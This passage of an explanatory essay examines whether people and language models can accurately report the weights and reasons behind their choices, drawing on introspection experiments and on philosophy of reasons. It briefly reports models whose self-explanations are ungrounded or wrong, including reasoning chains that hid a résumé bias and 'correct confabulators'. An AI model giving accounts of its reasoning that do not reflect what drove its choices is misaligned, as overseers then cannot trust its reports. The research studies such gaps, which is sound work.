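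Tables of attributes also make self-knowledge easier than it is in most of life. Someone viewing a flat has no list of nine labelled attributes and may be influenced by the smell of the stairwell. Morris and colleagues point out that social choices may also be harder to report, because people can have motives for not knowing about their biases or not admitting them. An employer may find it harder to report how much an applicant's surname mattered than a tenant would to report how much the size of a kitchen mattered.

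### Trust without stated reasons

People may judge very well without being able to say why they reached a judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studies skilled decision-makers at work, propose two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be predictable enough that cues reliably indicate outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through practice and good feedback.

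Recognising a friend's voice on the telephone meets both conditions. Voices are stable, and the friend's reply soon confirms or corrects each guess. This happens thousands of times over the years. The woman in the earlier example can't explain how she recognises the voice, but we have good reason to believe her.

The family doctors' situation is worse, although they can give plenty of reasons. A doctor who prescribes a drug to prevent heart disease may wait decades to learn whether the patient has a heart attack, and will never know what would have happened without the drug. Heart disease is predictable enough across large groups of patients, but an individual doctor has little chance to learn the pattern from her own cases. The stockbrokers get feedback within months, but share prices are hard to predict.

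An employer or a hospital can apply these conditions by examining the kind of task and the judge's history of feedback, without asking the judge for reasons. They can learn from this how likely the judgment is to be right, but not whether the judge used acceptable considerations. For example, a manager who quickly sees how each new employee turns out could develop an excellent intuition about applicants that depends partly on their postcodes.

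## Can a language model report the weights behind its choices?

Researchers can check a language model's account of its choices with the same method they use for people's. Models report their weights fairly well when a handful of named features determines the choice. It is harder to tell whether those reports come from the process that makes the choices. A handful of features is also far fewer than the thousands of small influences behind a subtraction.

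### Macbeth chooses a flat

A model that says it prefers large flats and chooses them may only be repeating what most people want. Dillon Plunkett and three colleagues ruled this out in *Self-Interpretability* by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

The researchers invented 100 agents, who each made one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. An agent's options always differed on the same five attributes, and the agent had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each one. The researchers put the attributes on a common scale, and the agent chose the option with the higher weighted sum.

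Suppose Macbeth's weight is 80 for natural light and −40 for floor area, and two flats differ only in these. The flat with the best light (1) and the largest area (1) scores 80 − 40 = 40. The flat with slightly poorer light (0.7) and the smallest area (0) scores 0.7 × 80 = 56, so Macbeth chooses the smaller, darker flat.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each agent. The examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices on behalf of each agent, and the researchers fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the agents' random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned most of what the examples implied about the weights.

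In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models more pairs of options and asked only how heavily they had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't infer the weights from those choices. The researchers averaged ten reports for each agent and compared them with the fitted weights.

| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
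|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reports by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models had never seen the agents' choices, and their near-zero scores show that common sense was almost no help. The researchers trained the models on accurate reports by giving them the correct weights for half the agents, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves, so the improvement can't come from memorising the answers.

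The last two rows cover 100 new agents that the models were not trained on, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Common sense does help here, because a model may choose the cereal it expects people to like and then report that same expectation. So a score of 0.46 for Valjean is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than a similar score for Macbeth.

The rise to about 0.70 is more impressive, since the examples of accurate reports covered other agents and other products. But part of the rise may come from learning what the scale means. A model that strongly avoids noisy products might first report a weight of 80, meaning that noise matters a lot, when the fitted weight is −80. Examples with negative weights would correct this mistake without improving the model's knowledge of its preferences.

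### What a correlation of 0.54 amounts to

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line relation with the other set accounts for. That share is about 29% for a correlation of 0.54 and about 56% for 0.75. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because fitting five weights to 50 choices gives only rough estimates.

A model could get these scores without knowing the size of any weight. Suppose it reports only +100 or −100, and the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100. If it always gets the direction right, the correlation between reported and true weights is 0.87. If it gets the direction right 93% of the time, the correlation is 0.75, and at 81% it is 0.54. The models did report a range of sizes, so this doesn't describe what they did. But a model that scores 0.54 could still get the direction wrong about one time in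 five, for example by reporting that Macbeth likes large flats when he avoids them.

Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models with the best human result, the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the people had no training in reporting their weights. But many of the people had an easier task, with only a single attribute to report.

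### A correct report with the wrong origin

An employer might learn from hiring handbooks that experience should count most, and therefore say that it counts most with her. If it does, her report is accurate. But if she began to favour good references instead, she would still say the same thing, because her report never depended on how she chose.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a report "grounded" if it arises from the process it describes, and reserve "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded. The employer's report is accurate but not grounded. The difference matters most when nobody can check a report against a long record of choices, because a grounded report should change when the process changes.

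The Macbeth experiment didn't settle whether the models' reports were grounded. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training the models on choices might, as a side effect, have disposed them to state the right weights. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) shows how easily such side effects arise. It describes training Qwen3-8B, an open model, to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question that wasn't in its training. Learning the answer to a prompt seems to have also taught it the answer to a question about that prompt.

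Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the Macbeth experiment had strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge instead of monitoring of the choice as it happens. A person can know that she is impatient without noticing her impatience in a particular meeting. They also re-examined other evidence that models can observe their own internal states. In one kind of test, simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. In another, four open models often confused an unusual prompt with direct interference in their internal states.

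Other results suggest a closer link between behaviour and report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers made a model risk-seeking solely by adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to its internal state. The model could still describe its taste for risk, which suggests that such descriptions draw at least partly on the state that drives the behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their behaviour using a fixed set of target explanations. The models' behaviour drifted during training, and their explanations matched the new behaviour better than the targets did, which would not be expected if the models were only repeating the targets.

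### Testing whether choice and report share a cause

To look for grounding inside the model, Atkinson and colleagues repeated the Macbeth experiment with the open Qwen3 models, in five sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the model's layers, so anything the model learned about the agents had to be in the adapter.

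The largest model learned to make good choices before it could report its weights accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the correlation between its fitted weights and the agents' weights was 0.82, but its report accuracy was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlation was 0.92 and the report accuracy was 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report anything.

The smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports of the random preferences stayed inaccurate. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored below zero, meaning they tended to report liking what they avoided. A model with no information about its weights would score about zero, so these models must have had some information and misused it. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation.

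Google's Gemma-4 models showed a similar difference between sizes. In a sample of 15 training set-ups, only runs with the 31-billion-parameter model combined good choices with accurate reports. But no Gemma-4 run showed a delay between learning to choose and learning to report, so the delay may be particular to Qwen3. It also disappeared when the Qwen3 model could write out its reasoning before answering. In that test, which the researchers ran only once, report accuracy stayed comparatively high throughout.

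The researchers then removed the adapter from successive layers. In the 32-billion-parameter model, which has 64 layers, the late version responded to these removals five or six layers earlier than the version from step 1,000. This suggests that information about the preferences had moved towards the beginning of the network. Atkinson and colleagues propose that the mechanisms for putting information into words can use only what is available early enough.

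The researchers tested whether location mattered using the 14-billion-parameter model, which reported badly when they trained all 40 of its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate, while training only later layers left their accuracy at or below zero. This is better evidence than the removals because the researchers controlled where the model could store the preferences instead of observing where it stored them.

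To compare what causes choices with what causes reports, they trained a small extra adapter for each new character twice, once on top of the early version of the large model and once on top of the late version. They kept 32 pairs of models in which both chose well but only the one built on the late version reported accurately. In each model, they gradually turned the extra adapter up from zero to full strength and estimated how much each part of the adapter affected the choice and how much it affected the numbers in the report. This gave two lists of scores per model.

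Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. Suppose an adapter has three parts, which score 3, 1 and 0 for the choice. If they score 3, 0 and 1 for the report, the similarity is 0.9, because the same part scores highest in both. If they score 0, 1 and 3 for the report, it is 0.1.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, both tasks depended most on parts of the network around layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reports still depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49, so the reports apparently drew on a part of the network that had less influence on the choices.

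Because these scores only estimate causal effects, the researchers also tested the effects directly. They switched off every part of an extra adapter except those that mattered most for one task, then measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. The models that reported accurately needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the effect. This supports the claim that the choice and the report share a cause, and the test doesn't require anyone to understand the report.

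The method can't yet certify an individual model, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Every accurate reporter was also built on the late version, so some of the difference may come from its longer training rather than from accuracy. Comparing 100 characters within the early version avoids this problem, but the correlation between similarity and report accuracy was only 0.197 there, so similarity explains about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Atkinson and colleagues also allow for a "correct confabulator", a model that reports its weights correctly through an ungrounded mechanism, like the employer with the handbook.

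### What a model can put into words

If accurate reports depend on where a model stores information, it matters which internal states the model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several related models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the model's internal state that makes that word more likely now or later in the text, on average over a thousand prompts. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, and they call the states that can be built from a few of these directions the J-space.

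In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

They also split the model's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part carried only 6–7% of the variation in a representation. Swapping that part alone put the substitute concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest. A small part of the model's representation of a concept therefore has most of the influence on whether the model names it.

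The model uses plenty of information that doesn't pass through this portion. Gurnee and colleagues gave it text with line breaks at a regular width and asked it to continue. It broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens. The researchers then altered the number directions so that any count in the forties became one in the sixties. The model's answer changed to "65", but the alteration didn't affect where it broke its lines. The results were similar across eleven passages.

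The intervention changes the model's answer about line length but not where it breaks lines, although the model needs the length for both. A correct answer would therefore not show that the answer and the line breaks depend on the same internal state. *Self-Interpretability* compared reports with choices without examining internal states, so it could not reveal whether the two depended on different ones.

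The lens can show the steps in a calculation as well as the final answer. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, which are steps a person could state and check. But each direction stands for a single word or part of a word, and no single word names a subtraction heuristic for results between 150 and 180. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that the lens lists concepts without the relations between them. A list containing "light" and "quiet" wouldn't show which counted more, or whether either counted against a flat.

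About 25 of the directions are meaningfully active at a typical moment, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal state. The lens captures reportable information imperfectly, so that information could account for more of the variation. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict whether a given task will use the J-space. Their evidence comes from their employer's models, though *J-Space*, a guide on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

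### Beyond five attributes

A rejected applicant may care less about average weights than about whether a different reference would have changed the result. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked 18 models about decisive factors like this, such as whether a change to the prompt would change the model's answer, or which part of the prompt would affect the output most if removed. They then ran the prompts repeatedly to see what the models did.

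In one example, adding a short misleading statement to a school maths problem changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models had said no when asked beforehand whether the addition would change their answer.

Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, and told it to use variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", words that programmers associate with loops. The model predicted that it would still call a built-in function and write no loop. In fact, all five of its attempts contained a loop, compared with two of five without the instruction. The model gave a sensible reason for its prediction, but it misjudged how strongly the names would influence its code.

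If a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, it can be right on 95% of such questions by always answering no. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much better each model did than a fixed guess based on its overall record. Models had limited skill by this measure, their skill varied between tasks, and stronger models did not always do better. Training improved the average skill of three families of open models, and some of the improvement carried over to kinds of question they had not practised. But tests across models suggested that they had become better at predicting behaviour, without necessarily gaining any special access to its causes.

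The Macbeth experiments are easier than most real decisions. Their preferences are simple sums, whereas Slovic's stockbrokers read a high dividend differently depending on a company's profit margins. A model could report an average weight for dividends accurately and still misdescribe every case in which the margins mattered. The experiments also use only five attributes. In the calculation above, a model that gets 93% of directions right would get all five right about 70% of the time, if its errors were independent. For the 24 considerations in the interview example, it would get them all right less than 20% of the time.

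Most importantly, the prompt names the attributes, so the model only has to supply numbers. In the hiring and exam experiments described earlier, a name or a hint shifted the model's reasoning without appearing in it. A prompt that listed only proper qualifications would have missed that influence. For neurons, there may be no names to list, since even the researchers' labels for the subtraction neurons are only approximate.

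Even a perfect report of attribute weights would summarise a pattern in the model's choices, like the weights fitted to the family doctors, and wouldn't describe those neurons. A weight of 80 for natural light would predict which flat the model chooses for Macbeth, whether 30 neurons produced the preference or 30,000.

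## Does a decision with no decisive factor have reasons at all?

A decision can have reasons even if no single factor decided it. Otherwise few decisions would have any, because a single consideration rarely settles a question. It is harder to say what makes an influence on a decision a reason for it. If Macbeth has a negative weight for floor area, the weight explains why the model picks small flats for him, and the model may report it correctly. But the researchers drew the weight at random, and it gives nobody a reason to want less space.

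Four views of reasons bear on this question. On the contributory view, a consideration is a reason for a decision if it counts in the decision's favour. On the responsiveness view, the decision-maker must also be moved by it because it counts in favour, whether or not she can say so. The endorsement view adds that she must regard it as counting in favour. On the audience view, people produce reasons mainly for one another, after they have decided.

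### Many considerations, none conclusive

The contributory view owes much to the philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) describes a man who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. He should break it, but the promise still counts for something. Ross calls such considerations prima facie duties. Each one tends to make an act right or wrong, and what the man ought to do depends on all of them together.

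The view that a reason must be decisive has an awkward consequence. In *How Do Reasons Accrue?*, Nair imagines a film and a restaurant on the far side of a bridge with a $25 toll. Neither alone is worth the toll, but together they are. If the film is worth $20 and the restaurant $15, their combined value of $35 exceeds the toll, and each is decisive because the trip isn't worthwhile without it.

With a concert worth 15 added, the trip is worthwhile without any one of the three attractions, so none of them is decisive. If only decisive factors were reasons, adding the concert would have left no reason to go.

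Critics can reply that nobody knows how to work out the balance of the separate considerations. Ross accepts that no principle leads from them to the verdict. He compares judging an act to judging a poem, whose overall beauty nobody deduces from its particular beauties and defects.

Jonathan Dancy goes further with the holism of reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out. On this view, a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. The fact that something looks red is normally evidence that it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is evidence that the thing is blue. If considerations can change their force and no rule combines them, a person could defend any decision as right "on balance".

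Dancy answers that when a consideration counts differently in two cases, something must explain the difference. If a gap between jobs counts against one applicant and not against another, the employer must explain why, perhaps by saying that the second was caring for a parent. She can also defend her judgment by comparing the case with simpler ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that holism requires only that any reason could count differently in some possible case, so some reasons may in fact always count the same way.

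Dancy also rejects the idea that a consideration's force is the force it would have if nothing else were relevant. He compares this to working out what one footballer contributed to a win by asking how the match would have gone with no other players on the field. Testing a neuron with the rest of the network switched off is open to the same objection. Ablation is more sensible, since it is like asking how the team would have done without him. But a strong team may win without any one player, and a network may likewise produce the same output without a neuron that contributed to it.

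### When two reasons are no better than one

Even when combining reasons doesn't change which option each one favors, their strengths don't always add up. Nair points out that if the film and the meal across the bridge are at the same time, the two together are no better a reason to cross than one of them. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go running, but together they may be a weaker reason, because the rain makes the heat easier to bear.

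In another of Nair's examples, John and Bill dislike each other and rarely go to the same party. Suppose that out of 100 parties, John alone goes to 18, Bill alone goes to 18, both go to 2 and neither goes to 62. The chance that exactly one of them will be at the next party is 36%. Learning that John is coming raises it to 18 in 20, or 90%, and so does learning that Bill is coming. Learning that both are coming lowers it to zero.

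Nair suggests that reasons add up only if they don't derive from other reasons. The film is a reason to cross the bridge only because there is a reason to see the film, and the same goes for the meal. When the film and the meal clash, nobody can act on both underlying reasons. But Nair concedes that the reasons to cross are also derivative in the original story, where they plainly do add up.

Probability handles the cases about belief better. *“Adding Up” Reasons* (Nair, 2021) defines the strength of evidence as the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a man remembers a documentary and a travel guide in which a bird had white feathers, while his friend remembers a textbook in which they were black. Each of the man's memories is twice as likely if the feathers are white, and the friend's is three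 times as likely if they are black. If the sources are independent, the man's two ratios multiply to 4, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, and the evidence favors white by 4 to 3. If the guide copied the documentary, the man's memory of the guide adds nothing, and the evidence favors black by 3 to 2.

The interview example could contain the same mistake. Suppose three of the applicant's fourteen advantages are two years in a similar job, a warm reference from that job, and knowledge of the trade's terms. If all three reflect the same two years, the employer has counted one thing three times. Counting it once lowers the total from +0.40 to +0.10.

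### Neurons that "speak for" an answer

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) applies the idea of adding up reasons to neural networks. It treats each neuron as a reason that counts for or against propositions with a certain strength.

The method begins with a set of sample cases. A neuron's activations across these cases form a list called its reasons vector. The analyst gives every case a starting probability, usually the same for all, multiplies it by e raised to the power of the neuron's activation in that case, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The neuron's strength for a proposition is

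strength = ½ × log (odds of the proposition afterwards / odds beforehand)

A positive number counts for the proposition and a negative number counts against it. This is the same measure used for the bird's feathers, except for the ½. To interpret a group of neurons, the analyst adds their vectors and repeats the calculation.

The three made-up heuristics from the subtraction section illustrate this. Suppose each is a neuron with an activation of 1 where the heuristic applies and 0 elsewhere, and the samples are four subtractions with the results listed below.

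| Correct result | Neuron for 150 to 180 | Neuron for a last digit of 8 | Neuron for remainder 4 after division by 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 151 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strength for "the result is 158" | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

The probability of 158 starts at 25%. No neuron alone raises it above 37%, but the three together raise it to 56%. So the method can count each neuron as a reason for 158, although none of them singles it out.

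To test whether such strengths matter to a model's output, Hornischer and Leitgeb had a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, classify excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In the last layer, they found the five positions of the internal state that counted most strongly for the model's correct answer and pushed their values far in the opposite direction. They also set the five that counted most strongly against that answer to their average values. Together, these changes flipped the answer for 97.9% of the positive excerpts and 98.6% of the negative ones.

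These positions clearly affect the answer, but the intervention was drastic. For positive excerpts, a position with an average of 1 and a current value of 2 would have changed to −9. The last layer also feeds directly into the output, so large changes there are likely to affect the answer whatever the positions represent. Hornischer and Leitgeb say they aimed for breadth over depth and that bigger models and harder tasks remain to be tested.

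A deeper difficulty is that speaking for a proposition, in this sense, means being evidence for it. The sound of a smoke alarm is a reason for people to believe there is a fire, but the alarm itself has no reasons. How strongly a neuron speaks for a proposition also depends on the samples. If an employer used to favour relatives, a neuron that responds to a shared surname would speak strongly for the proposition "the employer hired this applicant", but it would not follow that the surname is a reason to hire anyone.

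Hornischer and Leitgeb have a way to correct for unwanted influences. They trained networks to predict from census data whether a person earned more than a threshold, and penalised any difference between the sexes in how strongly the output indicated a high income. With a threshold of 25,000, this reduced the difference and the network performed just as well. But the calculation could not identify sex as the attribute to protect, so the researchers had to choose it.

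### Good reasons that nobody put into words

A person can also respond to good reasons that she couldn't list. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, illustrates this with Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, so he decides to turn Jim in. When the chance comes he can't do it, and he blames himself for being weak. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, although he has never drawn that conclusion. His reluctance to turn Jim in responds to what makes helping him right.

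Arpaly contrasts this with a boy who helps Jim because of some primitive reflex, like people's soft spot for animals with big eyes, and so isn't acting for reasons at all. Getting things right every time isn't enough either. A grocer who charges fair prices only to protect his profits does the right thing by accident, even in a world where the profit motive always leads to fair prices. In a later paper with the same main title, Arpaly says directly that an act earns moral credit through the content of its motive, not through statistical reliability.

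Critics have argued that Huck's conduct late in the novel doesn't fit Arpaly's reading. Arpaly answers that the case only needs to be possible, because a person with those motives would deserve credit even if Twain's Huck had others. This settles the philosophical point, but in a real decision someone has to find out what the motives were, and a person who can't state them can't help much.

Psychologists have suggested a more troubling explanation, that judgments like these have no reasons behind them. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) tested how people defend such judgments by asking participants whether an act was wrong, recording their arguments and arguing against them. The participants then rated their confusion, irritation and confidence, and whether they had relied on reasoning or a gut feeling. In one task, the researchers offered participants two dollars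 to sign a paper selling their souls, with a note at the bottom that it was not a binding contract.

The best-known story is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex while travelling in France, use two forms of contraception and come to no harm. *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) reports that most people immediately call this wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or suggest that the siblings will be hurt, which the story rules out. Many end by saying they can't explain it but just know it's wrong.

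The evidence for moral dumbfounding was thin for a long time. The 2000 study is a departmental report from Lund University, and an online course page, *Moral Dumbfounding*, calls it unpublished. A doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), describes it as the only direct evidence. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) critically re-examined the story.

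A participant may not believe the story's claim that no harm was done, or she may condemn the siblings for taking a risk that happened to turn out well, as people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. In either case she has a reason, even if she can't state it while an experimenter rebuts everything she says.

But people can use this defence for any gut feeling, including prejudice. We can test it by varying the case. If the participant objects to the siblings because of the risk, she should object less when the risk is smaller and more when it is greater. If her disapproval stays the same, the risk was not her reason.

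### Regarding something as a reason

The endorsement view is stricter about what counts as a reason. It starts from cases like that of a manager who refuses a request for leave when she is short of staff and has slept badly. Both made her more likely to refuse, but only the shortage was her reason. A natural explanation is that she thought the shortage counted against the leave, but would never have offered the bad night as a ground for refusing.

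McHugh (2024), in *On the Nature of Reasons*, analyses "R is a reason why P" as requiring that P happened because of R, with an optional condition about what the relevant agent believes. Bank deregulation can be a reason why the 2008 financial crisis happened even if no one has a view about it. A person's own reasons seem to require more, and the endorsement view makes the belief condition mandatory for them.

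Huck is the obvious counterexample, because he thinks that everything except loyalty to a friend counts in favour of turning Jim in, and that property rights outweigh that loyalty. The endorsement view would have to say that Jim's humanity was not Huck's reason for helping him, so Huck's worst beliefs would determine what his reason was. The view may also lead to an infinite regress. If the employer needs a reason for regarding references as relevant, she must regard that reason as relevant too, which requires a further reason, and so on.

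Defenders can answer both points by saying that regarding something as a reason does not require a conscious belief. An employer regards a reference as relevant if she relies on it, checks that it is genuine and changes her mind when it turns out to be a forgery. But Huck might well pass this test. The looser the requirement, the less it differs from Arpaly's view.

A thought experiment in Arpaly's later paper again shows how the two views differ. A clever teacher persuades two good people that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. The one who cares about morality as such begins to do it, while the one who cares about the people it would hurt still refuses.

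One could test an employer in a similar way by persuading her that references are worthless and seeing whether warm ones still sway her. If they do, their influence doesn't depend on her endorsing them. For language models, the closest existing evidence is the finding that some accurate reports share a cause with the choices they describe. That finding is about whether a model knows what influenced its choice, which it could know without judging that the influence was a good one.

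### Reasons for an audience

People may rarely have reasons ready before they decide. Someone choosing a seat on a bus doesn't usually prepare a defence of her choice, but she will come up with one if a friend asks. Haidt gives four reasons for considering the hypothesis that moral reasoning does not cause moral judgment. If people generally produce reasons after they decide, and mainly for others, then a network that decides without a list of reasons is not unusual. The family doctors who named more cues than they seemed to use are consistent with this account.

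If reasons come after the decision, though, a capable speaker can supply them for any decision. An employer who was swayed by a surname can cite the warm reference instead. Defenders of the audience view can reply that the strength of an argument doesn't depend on who offers it or when she thought of it. Listeners can read the reference, compare it with other applicants' references and decide for themselves whether it supports an interview.

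The reply addresses whether the decision was right, but not how it came about. Someone who asks why an employer rejected her usually wants to know both, and an argument for the rejection thought up the next day, however good, answers only the first question. The psychological claim is also too strong if it means that people always make up their reasons. The people who chose homes and films knew more about how much weight they gave each factor than observers could infer from their choices.

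### A right answer by a route that doesn't prove it

The sum 158 + 68 = 226 proves that 226 − 68 is 158, which gives anyone a conclusive reason to accept the answer. But the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B don't compute the answer this way. They push towards answers in a certain range, or with a certain last digit or remainder, so the proof justifies the answer without explaining how the model reached it.

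The heuristics' pushes toward an answer do bear on the question, and together they could even form a proof. For 226 − 68, rounding to 230 and 70 changes each number by less than 5, so the answer is within 10 of 160. The last digits show that it ends in 8, which leaves 158 and 168. Dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 2 for 226 and 5 for 68, so the answer must leave a remainder of 4, and only 158 does.

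The model combines these conditions differently from the proof. The proof rules out 168 because its remainder is wrong, however well it does on the other conditions. In the model, each condition contributes to a number's logit, and other contributions can outweigh it. With the three made-up heuristics, 158 beats 168 by 3 to 2. If a neuron that favours multiples of 8 fired by mistake and added 1.5 to their logits, 168 would win by 3.5 to 3, even though every correct heuristic was still in place.

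On the contributory view, the pushes still correspond to reasons for answering 158, much as the testimony of several fallible witnesses gives reasons to believe what they say. But the sum of the pushes isn't guaranteed to be right, so a user's confidence in the answer should rest on the model's record in subtraction. The responsiveness view can accept part of the mechanism as responding to reasons, since the neurons for the last digit respond to something that helps make 158 the right answer. The indirect heuristics have a weaker claim because they respond to only one of the two numbers.

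On the endorsement view, there is less ground for saying the model has reasons, because nothing in the subtraction experiments shows that it regards a last digit of 8 as counting in favour of 158. Reciting the proof afterwards would not show this either. On the audience view, the recited proof would be all anyone needs. That is hard to dispute here, since a user who asks for a subtraction wants the right number and can check it without trusting the model.

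### The applicant's fourteen advantages

No such check exists for the applicant. Only the considerations themselves can show that she should have an interview, so it matters which of them bear on the job. The surname she shares with the head of department is irrelevant to it. Suppose that two more of her fourteen advantages, such as the typeface of her letter and the football team she supports, are also irrelevant. Without these three, her total is −0.05.

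She still has eleven genuine reasons in her favour, but they no longer outweigh the objections. A decision can therefore have reasons without having enough to justify it. Testing the three irrelevant considerations one at a time would not have revealed this, because none of them was decisive.

The direction of a consideration needs checking too, since on Dancy's holism the same consideration can count for a choice in one case and against it in another. Her lack of experience with the firm's software normally counts against her. If the firm wants someone to test whether newcomers can learn the software, it counts in her favour, and a fixed weight of −0.17 has the wrong sign.

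The four views ask for different things in a case like hers.

| View | Content | Direction | Stability when the case varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory | The consideration bears on the job. | It favours the decision in this case. | Its force may vary, but some other difference has to explain why. |
| Responsiveness | What moves the decision-maker is the relevant feature itself. | It moves her the way it ought to count. | Her judgment follows the feature. This is evidence of what moves her, though a reliable accident could look the same. |
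| Endorsement | She regards the consideration as relevant. | She regards it as favouring the decision. | Its influence fades if she stops regarding it as relevant. |
| Audience | Others can see that it is relevant. | Others can check that it favours the decision. | She accepts it in similar cases, whatever first moved her. |

If someone can name the considerations behind a decision, a reader can judge their content and direction from a single case. Judging their stability requires comparing cases, and some faults appear only in that comparison. For example, no single chain of thought revealed the bias in Qwen3-8B's reasoning about résumés.

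## What is lost when many factors are reported as a few reasons?

People who ask an employer or a bank why they were turned down usually get two to four reasons. The reasons can all be true and still give a false picture of the decision. How misleading they are depends on who picked them and on whether they would still hold if the case were slightly different.

### Four reasons out of fourteen

Suppose the employer in the interview example writes to the applicant whose fourteen small advantages outweighed ten objections. The letter names four advantages: two years in a similar job, a clear covering letter, a warm reference and knowledge of the trade's terms. All four counted, and together they contributed 0.60, or 29% of the 2.10 in her favour. If they had been her only advantages, her total would have been −1.10 and she would not have got an interview. The letter also leaves out the objections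 and the balance between the two sides, whether or not that balance is itself a reason.

Since the fourteen advantages have equal weight, the employer can choose among 1,001 equally accurate lists of four for reasons of her own. Three of the advantages in the last section had nothing to do with the job: the surname the applicant shares with the head of department, the typeface of her letter, and her football team. An employer who drew four advantages at random would name at least one of these three about two times in three. But an employer who wants to look fair can choose one of the 330 lists that leave out all three, and the reasons she gives will still be true.

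A longer list would make this harder. It takes twelve advantages to outweigh the objections, but only eleven of the fourteen bear on the job. Any list long enough to explain the interview would therefore include something the employer would rather not mention.

### Fourteen considerations in three themes

Grouping the considerations avoids leaving any out. Suppose for now that all fourteen bear on the job and the employer sorts them into three themes.

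| Theme | Considerations | Weight | Total without it | Outcome without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 6 | 0.90 | −0.50 | no interview |
| Skills | 5 | 0.75 | −0.35 | no interview |
| References | 3 | 0.45 | −0.05 | no interview |

The three themes account for the whole 2.10, and each is decisive because it weighs more than the margin of 0.40. "There was no decisive reason for inviting her" is therefore true of the fourteen considerations but false of the three themes, although both describe the same numbers. Two people who disagree about whether a decision had a deciding factor may differ only in whether they are counting individual considerations or themes.

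However, being decisive is no evidence that a theme is sensible, because any group of three or more considerations is decisive, whatever it contains. Fourteen considerations can be sorted into groups of six, five and three in 168,168 ways, including alphabetically, and every way gives three decisive groups. Sorting them into seven pairs would give no decisive groups.

An honest grouping has to meet two conditions. The first is that the employer fixes it before she knows which applicant's result she will have to explain, and uses it for everyone. Otherwise she could group the shared surname with the references, on the grounds that the head of department's family can vouch for the applicant. The "references" theme would then consist of two real references and a surname, and it would still weigh 0.45 and be decisive.

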